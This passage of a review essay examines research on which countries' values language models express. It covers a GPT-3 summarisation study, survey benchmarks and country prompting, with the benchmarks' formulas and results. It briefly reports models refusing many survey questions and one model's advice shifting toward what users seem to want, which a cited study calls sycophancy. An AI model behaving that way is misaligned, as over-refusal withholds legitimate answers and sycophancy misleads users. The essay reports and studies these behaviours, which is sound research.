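GPT-3's weak command of some languages could also have distorted the values in its outputs. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the outputs were less faithful in languages more distant from English, and a quarter of those on Merkel made little sense. A model that handles a passage poorly is likely to produce stock phrases about its topic. This cannot explain the changes to the firearms act or Malcolm X's speech, which were in English. The team tested several of the other texts in both English and the original language. Comparing the two might have helped to separate the effects of language from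 those of culture, but neither version of the study reports the results by language.

When GPT-3 did write fluent German, French or Spanish, much of what it wrote could have come from domestic political debates. Johnson and colleagues connect the Merkel outputs with the first Trump administration. But Germans were also arguing about limits on immigration. The Christian Social Union, the Bavarian sister party of Merkel's own, repeatedly demanded an annual cap on refugees. Merkel told a young Palestinian refugee on television in July 2015 that Germany could not manage to take everyone, which is close to what GPT-3 wrote. In the same output, GPT-3 distinguished *Asyl* from *Flüchtlingsschutz*, two forms of protection in German law.

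The French have argued for decades about whether Islam threatens secularism, and the Stasi Commission's report led to a 2004 law against conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. The complaints in the Spanish output about cuts to social rights and about *violencia machista* (male violence against women) fit Spanish politics. A model trained on no American text could have produced similar outputs in all three languages.

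### Texts negotiated between countries

In the 2026 article, Johnson and colleagues suggest that joint authorship helps negotiated texts resist drift, or that careful wording does so by leaving a model "fewer rhetorical footholds" for reinterpretation. They recommend that developers use such texts as reference points when training and evaluating models.

The hypothesis rests on two texts, the UNESCO draft and the UN convention. The outputs for the UNESCO draft were so vague that the team's verdict is doubtful, and the preprint reported the opposite result for the convention. Even on the later count, GPT-3 kept the convention's value in 7 runs of 8, against 4 of 6 for the firearms act, which a single Australian state passed. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives *p* = 0.54. If GPT-3 were equally likely to keep the value in either text, a gap at least this large would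 occur more than half the time.

The convention's plain legal wording is a simpler explanation. It states who has which right, so even a close paraphrase keeps the value. Readers don't have to recognize irony, as they do with de Beauvoir, or know the speaker's policies, as they do with Merkel. Familiarity may also have helped. The convention dates from 1979, and its wording was probably in GPT-3's training data, along with many explanations of it. The UNESCO draft was too recent for that, and GPT-3's outputs on it were much looser.

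Johnson and colleagues report in the preprint that Burke's speech and the Colombian manifesto also kept their values, though no group of countries negotiated either text. The 2026 article omits both. GPT-3 did worse with the secularism passage than with any other text that has a run count, even though the passage came from an official commission and described a value that most French citizens were said to share. One country's report cannot refute a hypothesis about international agreements, but this result suggests that official, consensual wording does little to preserve a text's values when people elsewhere argue fiercely about its subject.

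## Later studies of whose values language models express

Some later accounts overstate the preprint's result. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli and her co-authors write that GPT-3 showed "a consistent US-centric perspective" across languages. The preprint reported that some of GPT-3's summaries changed the values expressed in some texts, while the values in other texts stayed the same.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Randomness, Not Representation* that early work in the field found a tendency in models to reflect the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. This is a broader claim than that GPT-3 has an American accent. Australia, France and Germany are also WEIRD, yet GPT-3 changed the values of texts from all three. A specifically American lean might explain why its summary of an Australian law argued against gun control, but a general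 Western lean would not.

### Asking models survey questions

Most later researchers have given models survey questions instead of texts to summarise. They use questions that people in many countries have already answered and measure how far the model's answers are from each country's. This replaces a reader's judgement with a number, but it no longer tests whether the values in a text change when a model summarises it.

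In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with responses to nationally representative surveys. All five models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. These countries include the United States, but also Sweden and the Netherlands, whose people differ from Americans on religion and many other subjects.

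Johnson built a test of her own, the World Values Benchmark, during an internship at Google, and ran it on the company's PaLM model in 2022. Instead of reading one generated answer, she took the probability that PaLM assigned to each possible answer. She averaged these over at least six paraphrases of each question, because small changes of wording could swing the result. She also corrected for PaLM's habit of giving high probability to answers such as "very important" whatever the question was. If *L*ᵢ is the model's score for answer *i* and *π*ᵢ its score for the same answer without a substantive question, the corrected probability is:

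*q*ᵢ = (*L*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (*L*ⱼ / *π*ⱼ)

Her main measure of a model's distance from a country was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability the model gave it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that a sizeable minority chose.

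PaLM came closest to the United States on whether freedom matters more than security, whether hell exists and whether abortion is justifiable. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, it came closest to Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from the Netherlands. Johnson later lists attitudes to homosexuality among the topics on which PaLM leaned towards the United States, which contradicts this result.

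Johnson combined ten questions to place PaLM on a map of world values, where it landed near Spain and Luxembourg. One scale of the map runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. On the first scale, the smaller of two PaLM versions scored 0.29 with single prompts and 0.78 after the paraphrasing and correction. Johnson concludes that simple prompting had exaggerated the similarity to American answers. Her later work therefore gives a reason to doubt that a few prompts can show which country's values a model expresses.

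Results for newer models are mixed. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey based on Hofstede's work. They asked each model to answer as "an average person", repeated the survey 50 times and compared the results with six countries' scores on scales such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Their title resembles the preprint's, but they do not cite it.

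Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, came closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. France was the only other Western country in the comparison. Because the study did not include Britain, Canada or Australia, its results cannot be used to separate American values from those of English-speaking countries in general.

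National averages can also hide differences of class. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated people, and of people in the more western countries of Europe. A person's country explained about as much of the variation as 15 personal characteristics combined. The survey has no American respondents, so the study cannot test whether the models lean toward American values, but its results suggest that part of what looks like a national lean may come from education and income.

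### What causes the lean

A developer's home country does not seem to determine whose values a model expresses. In Luther and Brown's test, both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came closest to the United States and furthest from China. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had three small models from the United States, Poland and China answer as people of different ages, sexes and levels of education in those countries. None did best on its home country, and the Chinese model's answers for Chinese people were the least accurate.

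These results fit the preprint's claim that the training text matters most, but later training matters too. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by David Rozado, who found that base models were fairly neutral on political tests, while models trained further to hold conversations leaned left. An American or Western lean in a current model may therefore have a different cause from the one Johnson and colleagues proposed for GPT-3.

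### Advice instead of opinions

A language model might answer survey questions differently from how it advises users. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, from users in ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey in the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.68 for Germany. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text.

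The comparison with the survey is doubtful, however, because the audit seems to use the wrong questions. It treats question 75 as a measure of views on gender roles and question 45 as a measure of views on divorce, but in the seventh wave of the survey these questions are about confidence in universities and respect for authority. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, also class them under trust in institutions and traditional authority. Unless the audit used the right questions and only misnumbered them, it compared advice about marriage with opinions on other subjects. This could explain some of the largest gaps, and perhaps the result on Japan.

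Comparisons between the replies do not depend on the survey. All three models gave more collectivist advice when users named their country than when they asked in English without naming one. When users also wrote in the local language, Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, while GPT-5.4's showed no clear change.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

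If naming a country changes a model's answers, it might also correct a cultural bias. In an early test, Durmus and colleagues built a set of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys in 2023. According to *CIVICS*, they found that asking a model to answer as someone of a given nationality changed its answers much more than translating the question did. Tao and colleagues report that such prompts brought the answers of GPT-4 and its successors closer to local opinion for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

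In Luther and Brown's study, naming the country in the prompt reduced the total distance between the model's answers and the national scores across six countries for seven of the eight models. But when told to answer as an average person from France, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones.

The wording of the prompt matters as well. Wedgwood and colleagues gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of country and language. They first measured the distance between people's answers in a country and the model's answer to the plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the distance that remained after changing the prompt, so a positive number means that the model's answers moved closer to local opinion:

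| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says which country they are from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

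Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but even GPT-5.4's distance fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. The distance could not have reached zero, because the model gave one answer where people gave several. If 62% of people in a country say yes and 38% say no, a model that answers yes is still 0.38 away from their answers.

The models improved most on religion and least on questions about institutions and democracy. Predictions helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models' default answers were already close to opinion in the English-speaking countries, which left less to correct. Their results therefore point to a default shared by English-speaking countries rather than a specifically American one.

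A model that predicts more religious answers for Jordan but misjudges trust in the country's institutions may be relying on a broad stereotype. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a related study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

### Whether the answers measure anything stable

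All these studies assume that a model's leanings are stable enough for a survey to measure. Khan and colleagues tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found three problems.

The first was instability. They gave the models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

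They found similar effects in a task that did not ask about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs of letters. The models' apparent preferences changed with the length of the rating scale, with whether they had to give reasons first, and with whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, especially on the preference between long-term and short-term thinking.

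Khan and colleagues then tested whether results on a few topics predict results on others. They had the models answer for 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the risk of drawing broad conclusions from a few topics is not specific to language models. That risk applies to the GPT-3 study as well, since an American framing of guns would not show that a model also expresses American views on marriage or welfare.

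The third test concerned country prompts. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. When Khan and colleagues optimised the prompts on examples of human answers, it was still 1.94 times as large. The opinions of people in another country were a better guide to a nation's views than the answers of a model told to answer for that nation. This is compatible with the gains that Tao and colleagues found, because an answer can move closer to its target and still be far from it. Part of the distance may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which tend to lie nearer the middle of the scale.

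The values a model expresses can depend heavily on whether it is allowed a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between two options and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced unequal values with a four-point scale that had no neutral answer. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

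They recommend that researchers who survey models publish their plans in advance and have others try to break their results, but they do not conclude that such surveys are worthless. Some results also hold across different methods. Tao and colleagues used different models and prompts from Wedgwood and colleagues, and both groups found default answers closest to those of English-speaking or other Western countries. There is much less agreement that the lean is specifically American.

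Refusals also complicate the results. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 4.6%. The researchers excluded every question that at least one of the ten models always refused. Many of these were on controversial topics, where a model's cultural values might be easiest to detect.

### Back to texts

A model's answers to a survey do not show how well it summarises. A model could give American answers about immigration and still summarise Merkel's speech accurately, just as a human translator can. None of these survey studies repeats the 2021 test, and Deas and McKeown's work on summaries of political news is closer to it.

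In *CIVICS*, Pistilli and her co-authors again used texts that take a clear position, but collected new ones and changed the task. Their 699 statements cover immigration, LGBTQI rights, disability rights, social welfare and surrogacy, in German, Italian, French, English and Turkish. Native or near-native speakers chose them from material published by governments, news agencies and civil rights groups. Three people separately labelled the values in each statement, then discussed the difficult cases, a safeguard the GPT-3 study lacked.

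The researchers measured whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, agreed with the statements. They also let the models respond at length. Responses differed most on immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare. Models refused to respond more often when a statement was in English or translated. This suggests a problem that GPT-3 rarely posed in 2021. A model that declines to discuss a statement does not convey the statement's values, though it does not distort them either. None of the statements came from the United States, so the dataset cannot show whether a model treats American values more favourably.

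### Whose values a model should express

A summary should reflect the values of its source. A reader who asks for a summary of Merkel's speech wants to know what Merkel thought, whether or not Germans, Americans or the model's developers agree with her. It is harder to decide whose values a model should express when it gives advice or discusses a contested subject without a source to follow.

Solaiman and Dennison drew on human-rights principles when they trained GPT-3 towards a chosen set of values, a method they called PALMS. Johnson and colleagues object that 77% of the people who rated the results were white and 74% were US citizens, so one culture strongly influenced what counted as acceptable. They raise a similar objection to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, because someone has to choose the principles.

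Claude's advice was very individualist, and GPT-5.4's was just as individualist. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's principles help to explain Claude's advice, but OpenAI did not train GPT-5.4 on those principles.

Johnson and colleagues have become warier of human rights as a common standard. In the preprint, they called Google's use of human-rights charters to guide its LaMDA model commendable, but also wanted models to reflect minority voices and a wider range of values. In the 2026 article, they warn that making any single framework universal, including human rights, risks "exporting a parochial ethic". This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation that developers use texts such as the UN convention on women's rights as reference points, since the convention is a human-rights treaty that commits states to equality between women and men even where most people reject that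 equality.

Johnson instead proposes that developers first publish how a model's answers compare with those of different populations, and then decide with policymakers, social scientists and affected communities whether to change the model's answers. This would make the decision more open, but someone would still have to make it. For example, knowing that PaLM's answers about homosexual neighbours resembled Russia's does not settle whether Google should have changed them, including for users in Russia.

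Adapting advice to each country also has drawbacks. Jeripity Venkata treats advice that is more individualist than local opinion as a fault, but also describes GPT-5.4's adjustment to a user's stated country as a form of sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. An Indian woman who asks whether to give up her career after marriage may hold a minority view in her country, or may be asking because she disagrees with her family. Advice fitted to the national average would then reflect the majority's values instead of hers.
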